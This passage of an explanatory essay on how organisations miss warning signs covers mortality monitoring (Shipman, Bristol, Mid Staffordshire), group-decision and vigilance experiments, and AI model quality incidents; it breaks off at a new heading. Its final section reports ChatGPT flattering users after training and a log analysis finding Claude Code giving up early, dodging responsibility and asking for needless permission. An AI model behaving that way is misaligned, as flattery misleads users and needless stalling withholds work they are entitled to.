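where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, which means accepting a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change if it is real. With rates of 5 and 5.36 per cent, the analyst needs roughly 59,000 cases in each group.

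If the analyst instead compares affected cases with unaffected ones, the failure rates are 50 and 5 per cent, and about a dozen cases in each group are enough to detect the difference. That number is rough because the approximation is poor for such small samples, but about six of the dozen affected cases would fail, compared with perhaps one of the unaffected ones. About 1,500 cases in all would include a dozen affected ones.

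This formula assumes that the analyst already knows which group to look at. An analyst who doesn't know can search for it, provided the records contain the right label. Even after trying 1,000 different ways of splitting the cases, and tightening the standard of proof to allow for all those attempts, the analyst would need only about 35 cases in each group by the same rough formula. A missing label is a much bigger obstacle, as it was for GM's engineers when the old and new switches had the same part number.

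### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients for more than 20 years before police arrested him in 1998. The official inquiry counted 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, many of them older women (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*).

The excess deaths showed up in routine paperwork. In 2001 Professor Richard Baker reviewed Shipman's practice at the request of the government's chief medical officer. He counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or at his practice, and compared them with the number expected from other local GPs. By 1998 Shipman had signed 175 more certificates than expected for women aged 65 or over, and 49 more for men of that age. The total was almost exactly the number of victims in that age group whom the inquiry confirmed in 2002.

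Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when a running statistical test would have caught Shipman. Their test, a close relative of the CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a raised death rate against the evidence for a normal one, allowing for the number of deaths expected. They applied it to his patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. It could have raised the alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

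The range is very wide, and the later article by Spiegelhalter and Best gives only the earlier date. By their count, nearly 200 of the 260 confirmed and probable victims died after the end of 1985, so an alarm then might have saved most of them, whereas by 1997 it could have saved only a few. But they say that detection was possible "only theoretically", because nobody had ever had data on death rates among individual GPs' patients. Part of the range may arise because murders stand out more among deaths at home than among all the deaths of a doctor's patients. In 1985, though, an analyst would have had no particular reason to look at deaths at home.

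A back-test on a known murderer also cannot show how many other doctors the same test would have flagged. Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London addressed this for the inquiry in *Following Shipman* (2003). They drew CUSUM charts for 1,009 GPs in five English health authorities, using annual deaths from 1993 to 1999. A chart designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. One designed to detect an increase of four standard deviations flagged 12, again including him.

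The researchers put the more sensitive chart's false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, but 32 of its 33 alarms were for someone other than Shipman. The 5 per cent covers only cases where chance is mistaken for a real difference in death rates, not cases where a real difference has an innocent cause. Most of the extra alarms probably came from poor data or from patients in nursing homes and hospices.

The stricter chart spared 21 of these doctors, but it would have been slower. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that in the early 1990s Shipman had about ten more deaths a year than expected, or 1.7 standard deviations above normal. By 1998 he had nearly 40 excess deaths and was 6.6 standard deviations above normal. If the strict chart followed the usual rule, its k was half of four, or 2. Because 1.7 is below 2, his running total would have tended to fall back towards zero even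 while he was killing about ten people a year. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into baby deaths at a Chester hospital, estimated that the 12-doctor chart would have signalled about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

Someone then had to find out whether the other 11 doctors were murderers. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) looked into the five who worked in West Sussex. After adjustment for age and sex, their patients' death rates were between 1.45 and 2.39 times the county average. But of the 257 patients who died in the years that triggered the alarms, 156 died in nursing or residential homes, and only 23 died at home or elsewhere outside an institution.

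In a slow and expensive review, two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients and found no evidence of poor practice. But in 39 cases the notes contained too little for either GP to be sure of signing the death certificate, so the review could not fully clear the doctors. Billett and colleagues also warn that an analyst who explains away deaths in nursing homes might miss poor care there.

At the same rates, charts for the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would flag about 290 doctors other than Shipman at the stricter setting and 860 at the looser one. The true figures might be lower, because nearly half of the 11 came from one county where many patients seem to have lived in care homes. Spiegelhalter and Best thought monitoring was feasible with good data, but only as a screening tool to be followed by cautious investigation in several stages.

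### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, far more children died around the time of heart surgery than at comparable hospitals. Spiegelhalter and colleagues ran the same kind of test on heart operations performed there from 1984 to 1995 on babies under one year old.

A fair test of surgeons has to allow for how ill their patients were. *Debate*, an article on methods for monitoring surgery, gives a common form of CUSUM that does this by replacing x(t) − k with a score for each patient. If p is the patient's expected risk of dying and the test is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the score is log[2/(1 + p)] if the patient dies and log[1/(1 + p)] if the patient survives. For a patient with a 10 per cent risk, the total rises by 0.60 after a death and falls by 0.10 after survival. For a patient with a 50 per cent risk, it rises by only 0.29 after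 a death and falls by 0.41 after survival. The test therefore does not penalise surgeons for accepting difficult cases, provided the estimated risks are right.

At Bristol the test could have raised an alarm once the Cardiac Surgical Register for 1991 was published. The register presumably mattered because nobody could estimate how many deaths to expect among babies at Bristol without knowing how many died elsewhere.

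An earlier alarm from a chart might have achieved little, however, because the Department of Health received other evidence of the problem and sent such problems back to the hospital concerned. According to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), which reviewed the Bristol case as background, the department had a specialist report describing poor outcomes there. An anaesthetist also handed one of its medical officers an envelope of surgical data. The earlier inquiry into Bristol concluded that it was unclear who was responsible for monitoring the results of surgery.

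The Bristol reconstruction also provides little evidence about false alarms. Spiegelhalter and colleagues included a team of London surgeons who operated on adults, and found no significant deviation from the expected results. This result is reassuring about the method, but it does not show how many other children's units would have crossed the threshold in the same years.

Even a well-designed mortality chart can detect a problem only after deaths have occurred. *Properties of the cumulative risk-adjusted mortality (CRAM) chart* (Sismanidis, Bland and Poloniecki, 2003) used simulations to study how many deaths occur before the chart detects a doubled death rate. A unit that does few operations could take years to record enough deaths.

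### Mid Staffordshire: an alarm that people explained away

Brian Jarman, a doctor who sat on the Bristol inquiry's panel, was alarmed that nobody had exposed the problem there sooner. He founded a unit at Imperial College to calculate a death rate for every hospital in England, adjusted for the patients it treated. Dr Foster Intelligence, a company partly owned by the government, published the results in newspapers. Stafford hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, had a high rate. Many patients received appalling care there between 2005 and 2008. The people responsible for the hospital saw the figure and attributed it mainly to poor record-keeping.

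To calculate a hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR), analysts use facts such as age, diagnosis, other illnesses and type of admission to estimate each patient's risk of dying, then add up these risks to get the expected number of deaths. They divide the actual number of deaths by the expected number and multiply by 100. In one of Jarman's tables, Mid Staffordshire had 878 deaths in 2005–06 against 707 expected, a ratio of 124.

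Clerks turn doctors' notes into diagnosis codes, and a wrong code can raise the ratio without any change in care. If someone dies of an undiagnosed cancer and a clerk codes the admission as abdominal pain, the calculation counts the patient as low risk. The trust's figures for 2005–06 showed signs of such miscoding, with ratios of 220 for abdominal pain and 301 for syncope (fainting), which rarely kills directly. But the ratio was also 149 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a specific and serious lung condition, for which bad coding is a less obvious explanation.

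For coding to explain the whole excess, better records would have had to raise the expected number of deaths by 171, or 24 per cent, which is a large increase. But people at the trust had some reason to distrust the figures, because the trust's ratio for 2005–06 kept changing. Early in 2007 Dr Foster's monitoring software put it at 114. In April the company's *Good Hospital Guide* put it at 127, the fourth worst in England, after analysts had updated the national average and changed the method. Later versions gave 124 and then 117. All four ratios were higher than chance would readily explain, but managers could reasonably question what the ratio measured.

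According to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry, the trust decided in June 2007 to review the notes of every patient who had died in 2006–07 to check the coding. It also banned staff from using fainting or abdominal pain as a code when a patient left. The trust could have asked doctors to use a sample of the same notes to judge the more important question of whether these patients had received proper care, but its discussions were entirely about coding.

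The coding explanation was partly true, which made it harder to dismiss. Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013) reports that the trust commissioned a study from CHKS, a rival supplier of hospital statistics, which found poor clinical note-keeping. But this did not rule out poor care, and a hospital that neglects its notes may well neglect its patients too.

Dr Foster's advice to hospitals with high ratios may have encouraged the delay. It listed several things to check, with the data first and the quality of care only fourth. A trust that followed the list in order could spend months checking its coding while patients remained at risk.

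The regional health authority commissioned Birmingham University to analyse the mortality ratios, aiming to rebut them. Its director of performance, Steve Allen, told the inquiry that he was deeply sceptical of the ratio because he found it inconceivable that half the deaths at George Eliot, another hospital in the region, were avoidable. But George Eliot's ratio was 143, meaning 143 deaths for every 100 expected. Even if all the deaths above the expected number had been avoidable, which no competent analyst claimed, they would have made up 30 per cent of deaths, not half.

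Peter Shanahan, the authority's finance director, saw the figures as a cause for concern but was not unduly worried, because he had no other evidence and neither members of parliament nor local scrutiny committees had raised the matter. His reasoning is close to Westrum's fallacy of centrality. Patients and their relatives were complaining, but Whitfield writes in *Data blindness* that the trust almost wilfully ignored them.

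The Department of Health noted in a briefing that 98 per cent of patients survived their stay in hospital. This was true of England as a whole, but a survival rate can obscure a large rise in deaths. At a hospital where 2 per cent of patients normally die, a quarter more deaths would reduce survival only from 98 to 97.5 per cent.

From April 2007 Jarman's unit also ran monthly CUSUM charts on 119 diagnoses and procedures at each hospital, looking for a doubling of the odds of death. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* reports that the Healthcare Commission, then the hospital regulator, received 11 alerts about the trust before or during its investigation of 2008–09, a number the regulator called unprecedented. By August 2010 the regulator's successor had reviewed and closed 87 alerts from across England and escalated eight of them, all about Mid Staffordshire.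 An alert about a hospital already under investigation was much more likely to lead to action, which may partly explain why this record looks far better than one murderer among 12 flagged GPs.

*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a paper by Jarman's colleagues on whether such alerts affect later deaths, describes the alerts as critical in triggering the first investigation. The public inquiry gave the alerts some credit, but concluded that the truth had come out mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining. The inquiry's judgement is probably safer on this point, since Jarman's colleagues were assessing their own system.

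### What a mortality ratio measures

Jarman accepted that the ratio cannot identify avoidable deaths, because only an expert who reads the case notes can judge whether a death was avoidable. His first table for Mid Staffordshire shows 1,197 more deaths than expected over the 12 years to March 2008, and his revised table shows 1,074. The totals differ because the estimate of expected deaths changed, and neither is a count of patients killed by poor care.

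Critics went further and doubted that the ratio was useful for judging care. Jarman replied that hospitals with the highest ratios also had more dissatisfied patients, who complained, for example, that doctors had not discussed their fears with them. This is some evidence that the ratio was related to quality, although patients' answers may also reflect how ill they were. Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service, disliked league tables and thought no single measure could capture a hospital's quality, but saw no alternative to using imperfect ones.

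The league table would not have led an inspector to Stafford first. In the same region and year, George Eliot, Good Hope and Burton hospitals all had higher ratios, at 143, 132 and 130. Six of the ten trusts with the highest ratios in the country were in the West Midlands. Poor care across the region or regional coding practices could explain that.

The following year's figures are some evidence that coding was not the whole explanation at Stafford. In the revised table, the trust's ratio fell from 113 in 2007–08 to 92 in 2008–09, while the regulator was investigating. If better coding alone had lowered the ratio, expected deaths per admission would have risen, but they stayed at 5.1 per 100. Actual deaths fell from 946 to 818, even though the hospital admitted more patients. Care may have improved under scrutiny, but the hospital may also have admitted healthier patients or sent more dying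 patients elsewhere, which would lower the ratio because it counts only deaths in hospital.

Hospitals still have to make this judgement. SFH's *A guide to HSMR and coding* (2023), from another English trust, reports an HSMR of 122, which was above the expected range, and a newer official ratio of 103, which was within it. The trust had a backlog of records without a proper diagnosis code, and its guide describes a high ratio as a possible sign of a problem and a reason to investigate. Managers there in 2023 had much the same information as managers at Stafford in 2007, and could not have told from the ratios alone whether patients were receiving bad care.

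## Experiments on noticing, sharing and speaking up

The managers at Stafford had an alarming figure and explained it away. An inquiry can establish that this happened, but nobody can rerun the meetings with one thing changed. Experimenters can come close to this. They choose what each person knows, know the right answer in advance, and assign people to conditions at random, so neither hindsight nor the selection of cases by outcome distorts the comparison. However, they mostly study students for an hour or so, while the failures in the inquiries involved professionals and developed over years.

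### Facts that stay with one person

A hidden profile is a task in which group members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give the example of three people choosing between two options, A and B. Seven equally convincing facts favour A and four favour B. Everyone knows the four facts for B, but only one of the facts for A is known to all three people.

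| Member | Facts known for A | Facts known for B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A |

Suppose a group has to decide whether the software has a fault or the users are making mistakes. Each person arrives with four reasons to blame the users and three to blame the software. They all blame the users before anyone has spoken, although together they have a much better case for blaming the software.

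Discussion may not correct this. Each member lacks four of the facts for A and needs to hear at least two of them to see A ahead. If the colleague who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance of hearing at least two is only about 35 per cent. A fact that all three know has a 66 per cent chance of coming up, since any of them might mention it. Stasser and Titus also expected people to bring up mainly the facts that support what they already prefer. If that cuts the chance of mentioning a fact for A to 20 per cent, the chance of hearing at least two drops to 18 per cent.

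In their experiment, 228 psychology students met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four, while all three had the same number of bad points. In 18 groups every member read everything, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, although the group together had all eight. Of these groups, 18 per cent chose A, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

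Discussion made the students' choices slightly worse. When the experimenters had slanted the information towards B, 61 per cent of students preferred B before the discussion and 75 per cent did afterwards. After talking, students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but hardly any more of the bad points that their colleagues could have told them about.

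Stasser and Titus split the early support between B and C in some groups, hoping that disagreement would help, but only 12 per cent of those groups found A. The seven groups that chose A with scattered information all happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start. This is discouraging for a lone engineer with the right explanation, though seven groups is a very small sample.

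The basic result has held up well. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Whether people met in person or communicated by computer made no clear difference.

Failing to share information may not be the main problem. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Discussion concentrated on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision. That supports the view that people should say what they alone know. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list other causes of failure, including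 having too much to remember and recalling mainly what supports one's first choice. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would miss a hidden profile even if their members exchanged every relevant fact, because people judge new facts by whether they fit the view they already hold, a bias that a shared database would not correct.

A group's success also depends on whether its members believe the problem has a definite answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then discussed it. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, while others believed they would have to make a judgement on incomplete evidence. When the crucial clues were scattered among the members, about two thirds of the groups that believed they had enough evidence named the right suspect, compared with about a third of the others.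 Staff at the Coal Board or the Post Office might have looked harder for missing facts if they had believed there was a definite answer to find.

One reason for caution is that experimenters build hidden profiles on purpose. In an ordinary meeting, the facts everyone knows may well support the right decision, and dwelling on them then does little harm. Nobody seems to know what share of real decisions are hidden profiles. The 1999 outbreak in New York looks like one, since doctors and vets each held facts the others needed, but people tend to hear about such cases only after they have gone wrong.

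### Slow change and a disowned experiment

Vaughan's account of Challenger implies that people accept a gradual decline more readily than a sudden one. An experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seemed to confirm this. The researchers showed 76 people, mostly students, photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the total. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent.

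Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds before the estimate jumped to $14. The other half saw it rise gradually, by about 40 cents a round, to the same $14. In the last six rounds, when both groups judged identical estimates, those who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, and those who had seen the jump approved 24 per cent.

Participants had little financial reason to approve an estimate. They earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, or 56 cents for one of $14, but faced a one in ten chance of being checked and fined $5, an average loss of 50 cents. In a second study, 74 people went through 12 such rounds and then estimated the jar's contents themselves. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after a slow climb and $10.23 after a jump. The slow climb appears to have changed how much money people saw in the jar as well as what they would approve.

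Max Bazerman, one of the two researchers, wrote in a message last updated in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result. On Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Francesca Gino record who collected and held the data, he also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper and that he had never had the raw data.

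So the penny-jar result should not count as evidence for the normalisation of deviance. The failed replication does not show that slow change is easy to see, either. Gino and Bazerman had drawn on older work by the psychologist Daniel Simons, who found that people often miss gradual changes in a picture they are looking at. Bazerman's statement does not affect that work, but missing a change in a picture is quite different from accepting a worse standard at work.

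Slow change can also be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to psychology. Someone who compares each estimate only with the previous one will see a difference of about 40 cents each time, however far the total moves. The CUSUM chart was designed to address much the same weakness in charts that use one observation at a time. The best evidence for the claim that engineers come to accept what once alarmed them is still what the engineers at NASA and Thiokol wrote at the time.

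### Lucky escapes

When a shuttle came home with a burnt seal, the flight could count as a success or as a warning. To test which reading people prefer, Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one saved only by luck. The lucky manager's ratings were close to the successful manager's and significantly different from the failed manager's.

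That could be mere generosity towards a manager, so Dillon and Tinsley ran a second set of experiments to test what people would do themselves. Students operated a simulated Mars rover and decided how much to risk damaging its wheels. All of them saw data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about past near misses. Those who read it chose riskier options.

Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had read about near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This did not fit well with the explanation that people take more risk after a lucky escape because they sensibly treat the safe outcome as some evidence that the danger is smaller than it looked. If people can feel safer without changing their estimate, asking managers for the probability of failure would not reveal the change in their attitude.

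Near misses can make people either less careful or more careful. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who knew of earlier lucky escapes were less inclined to protect themselves against a storm. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how the near miss is described. People took more risk if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more care if they saw it as one that almost happened. For example, if a tree stops a mudslide just short of a house, people could conclude that the house is safe or that mudslides can reach it.

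Near-miss research also has more evidence from real organisations than most research in this field. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, researchers examined records of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more anomalies as near misses when its leaders stressed the importance of a project and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. The journal article, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, presents this emphasis by leaders as a way to change how people see such events. The records cannot rule out that leaders talked about safety when their staff were already worried.

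In a related study described by Georgetown McDonough School of Business, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that US airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning. The lack of improvement in the last case is the more useful finding here, because organisational blind spots involve events that look harmless.

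Much of this work comes from one small circle of researchers, and independent replications would be welcome. At least one result also counts against the wider claim that people judge decisions by how they turned out. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reran an experiment in which chance outcomes had affected how ethical people thought a decision was, and its main planned analysis did not confirm the original finding. The experiment concerned ethics rather than risk, so this result weakens the case for the near-miss effect only a little.

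### Many witnesses

Even a problem that everybody notices may go unreported if each witness expects someone else to act. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané published the classic test of this idea. Students at New York University sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. During the conversation they heard what sounded like another participant having a seizure, but the voice was a recording.

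Of the students who thought nobody else could hear the seizure, 85 per cent went for help before it ended. The figure was 62 per cent among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who believed four others were. Everyone in the first group eventually reported the seizure, but more than a third of the last group never did.

This result suggests that a victim is about as likely to get help from a group as from a single witness, although people often cite it to show that a victim is worse off in a crowd. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of going for help and decide independently, the chance that at least one will go is about 84 per cent. With two people at 62 per cent each, it is about 86 per cent, and with a single listener it was 85 per cent. An organisation that counts on a hundred observers may have about as much protection as one observer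 would give it.

The intercom kept the students from seeing how others reacted. In another experiment published that year, Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it. When three participants sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups.

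Most organisational problems are more like smoke of unknown origin than like a seizure. Nobody in the room knew whether the smoke mattered, and each person could see two others calmly carrying on. Here more witnesses did make things worse, because each person took the others' hesitation as a sign that nothing was wrong. This resembles Westrum's fallacy of centrality, except that calm faces, rather than the absence of reports, reassured people.

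In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by a modest 0.35 standard deviations on average. The reduction was smaller when the situation was clearly dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when the bystanders knew each other. Colleagues usually know each other, which may weaken the effect in organisations. But a strange total in a spreadsheet does not look dangerous, so the effect could be near its full size in the cases that matter for blind spots.

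This research gives a reason to send alarms to named staff, as the American control on audit logs requires. Someone who knows that nobody else received the alarm is in the same position as the student who thought no one else could hear.

### Rare faults and reliable machines

Organisations also pay people to watch for trouble. These people can't assume that the job belongs to someone else, but they seldom encounter any trouble. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

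The likely reason is that searchers learn when to give up. If almost every search finds nothing, it makes sense to stop sooner, and answering "no" becomes a habit. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct a response they had just made, and the extra misses largely disappeared. This suggests that many searchers had seen the tool but, out of habit, pressed the wrong key too quickly. Wolfe's group later used a harder task with images of real luggage, and found that rare targets caused extra misses even when people could correct their responses. So a second look probably helps, but how much depends on the task.

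As a system improves, its checkers may miss a larger share of the remaining faults. If a company reduced faults from one case in ten to one in a hundred, and its checkers behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, undetected faults would fall from 16 per thousand cases to 3. That is about twice as many as a manager would expect if they assumed the checkers would stay as sharp as before.

Automatic monitoring systems create a similar problem for the people who supervise them. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in if it missed a malfunction. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

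People caught about a third of the failures when the automation's reliability was constant and about 80 per cent when it varied. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures in both conditions, which shows that they could supervise the automation. The participants who missed many failures had other work to do, and it was reasonable for them to direct their attention where it seemed to be needed. The same is true of most employees who check a computer's output between other duties.

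In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for those who received sound advice.

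Every group in this trial worked with AI, so the trial cannot show whether the advice helped overall. The planted mistakes were also very common, appearing in half of all cases. Wolfe's results suggest that doctors would miss a larger share of mistakes if they were rare, though rare mistakes would hurt fewer patients.

### What carries over to real organisations

People in a workplace have some advantages over people in a laboratory. The students who chose a president had to hand back their papers before the discussion, so they argued from memory. People in an organisation can look at the documents again, and they know one another. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a mystery to solve and varied whether the members already knew each other. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included familiar people did better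 when the clues were scattered. The familiar groups pooled what they knew, while the strangers tended to add up their separate opinions. An experiment on strangers therefore probably exaggerates how badly colleagues within one team share facts, but it may describe quite well how they are shared in a meeting between two departments that rarely talk, or in a call between a contractor and its client.

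None of these experiments put anyone's job at risk. A student who mentions an awkward fact about a fictional candidate loses nothing by it, but Russell at Thiokol and the analysts at the rating agencies had employers and customers to think about. In a company, fear therefore adds to the problems seen in the experiments, which show how a group can fail even when all its members mean well and are free to speak. Because such failures can happen without fear, an investigator who finds an unshared fact does not have proof that someone was hiding it.

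The experimenters also told people what to look for. Wolfe's volunteers knew they were searching for tools, and Parasuraman's participants knew what a failing gauge looked like, but Fujitsu's staff did not know that duplicated cash pouches were a symptom of anything. For that reason alone, the miss rates in these studies probably understate how often people would miss a fault that nobody has described yet.

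Time is the hardest difference to judge between experiments and workplaces. A participant gets one chance to notice a problem, or a few hundred within an hour, whereas a workplace fault may recur for years. Repetition should help a great deal if each occurrence gives an independent chance of recognising the fault. If each of Horizon's 112 possible duplicate pouches had given somebody an independent 3 per cent chance of recognising the bug, the chance that nobody would recognise it would have been about 3 per cent. But the chances were not independent, because the same innocent explanation was available every time.

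## Faults in AI models that their makers could not at first explain

Companies that run AI models can explain away almost any complaint, because a model's answers vary by chance and some users get a bad one every day. An unusually large number of people complained about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in August 2025 and again in March 2026. In each case, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and later traced them to three separate changes.

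Anthropic published its own accounts in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and, for its programming tool Claude Code, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Two more cases concern habits that ChatGPT developed in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers flattery, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) covers increasingly frequent mentions of goblins. The dates below come from these four reports and OpenAI's shorter statement of 29 April 2025.

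| Fault | Introduced | First complaints | Investigation | Explanation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | Early Aug | Late Aug | By 4 Sep | From 4 Sep, complete by 18 Sep |
| Claude: stray characters in answers | 25 Aug 2025 | No separate date | Late Aug | By 2 Sep | 2 Sep |
| Claude: likeliest word dropped | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | No separate date | Late Aug | By 17 Sep | 4 Sep for one model, 12 Sep for another |
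| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 Mar 2026 | Soon afterwards | Early Mar | Known from the start | 7 Apr |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 Mar 2026 | No separate date | Already under way | By 10 Apr | 10 Apr |
| Claude Code: answers kept too short | 16 Apr 2026 | No separate date | Already under way | By 20 Apr | 20 Apr |
| ChatGPT: flattery | 24–25 Apr 2025 | By 27 Apr | 26–27 Apr | 29 Apr, in more detail 2 May | 27–29 Apr |
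| ChatGPT: goblins | By Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2025, again after GPT-5.4 | By 29 Apr 2026 | Partial, from mid-Mar 2026 |

Both companies sometimes undid a change before they fully understood it. A company can do this only if it knows which change to undo. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days and worked out the details later. General Motors could not do the same with a switch that was already in people's cars.

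### Several causes that look like one

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers that would give Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, a much longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. From 5 August a routing fault sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, and those requests got worse answers. As the earlier calculation showed, a fault that affects so few requests barely changes the overall failure rate, and the first complaints may have been unrelated to this fault.

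On 29 August Anthropic's engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and it accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic admits that it did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

By then two newer faults were confusing matters. One was a wrong setting that occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other came from a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a chip. Haiku 3.5 is the only model it is confirmed to have affected.

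Users' experiences also varied widely. Once the wrong server had answered someone, it would probably answer their follow-up questions too, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so customers there had little reason to suspect a problem.

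The Claude Code faults of 2026 overlapped less, which caused a different kind of confusion. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

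The timing would have baffled anyone looking for a single cause. Restoring high effort on 7 April did not help people whose sessions were still losing their reasoning. From 10 to 16 April none of the three faults was active, and then a new one began. A user who saw Claude Code get worse, recover for six days and get worse again might well suspect the company of turning the quality up and down.

The deleted reasoning had a second symptom, which users reported as a separate problem. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing work stored from the previous turn. Because the bug kept changing the conversation, the system had to reprocess more of it, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The investigators therefore had to identify three causes of one vague complaint and also recognise that one of them, this bug, had led to a second complaint.

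Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, so the change was not a blind spot. Users had complained that the program seemed to freeze, and in the company's tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic announced the change in the program and repeatedly made the setting easier to see, but most users didn't change it. That doesn't show they approved, since many people never change a default.

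The decision also gave Anthropic a convenient explanation for complaints that had other causes. Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), she found that Claude had gone from researching a problem first to editing first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that, in her logs, cases of Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

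Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, while medium effort was still the default. He made the fair objection that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so an analyst reading stored transcripts could think reasoning was missing when it was only hidden. He also defended medium effort and explained how to raise the setting. Another user answered that Claude was rushing to finish even on high effort, which suggested that the setting was not the whole explanation. Cherny asked for examples to see "if it's within variance".

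Laurenzo dated the decline to about February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later identified. On 9 February the company had also begun letting a new model set the length of its own reasoning. Cherny said that this tended to work better, but some of the early complaints may have had a cause missing from the final report.

### Causes hidden by something else

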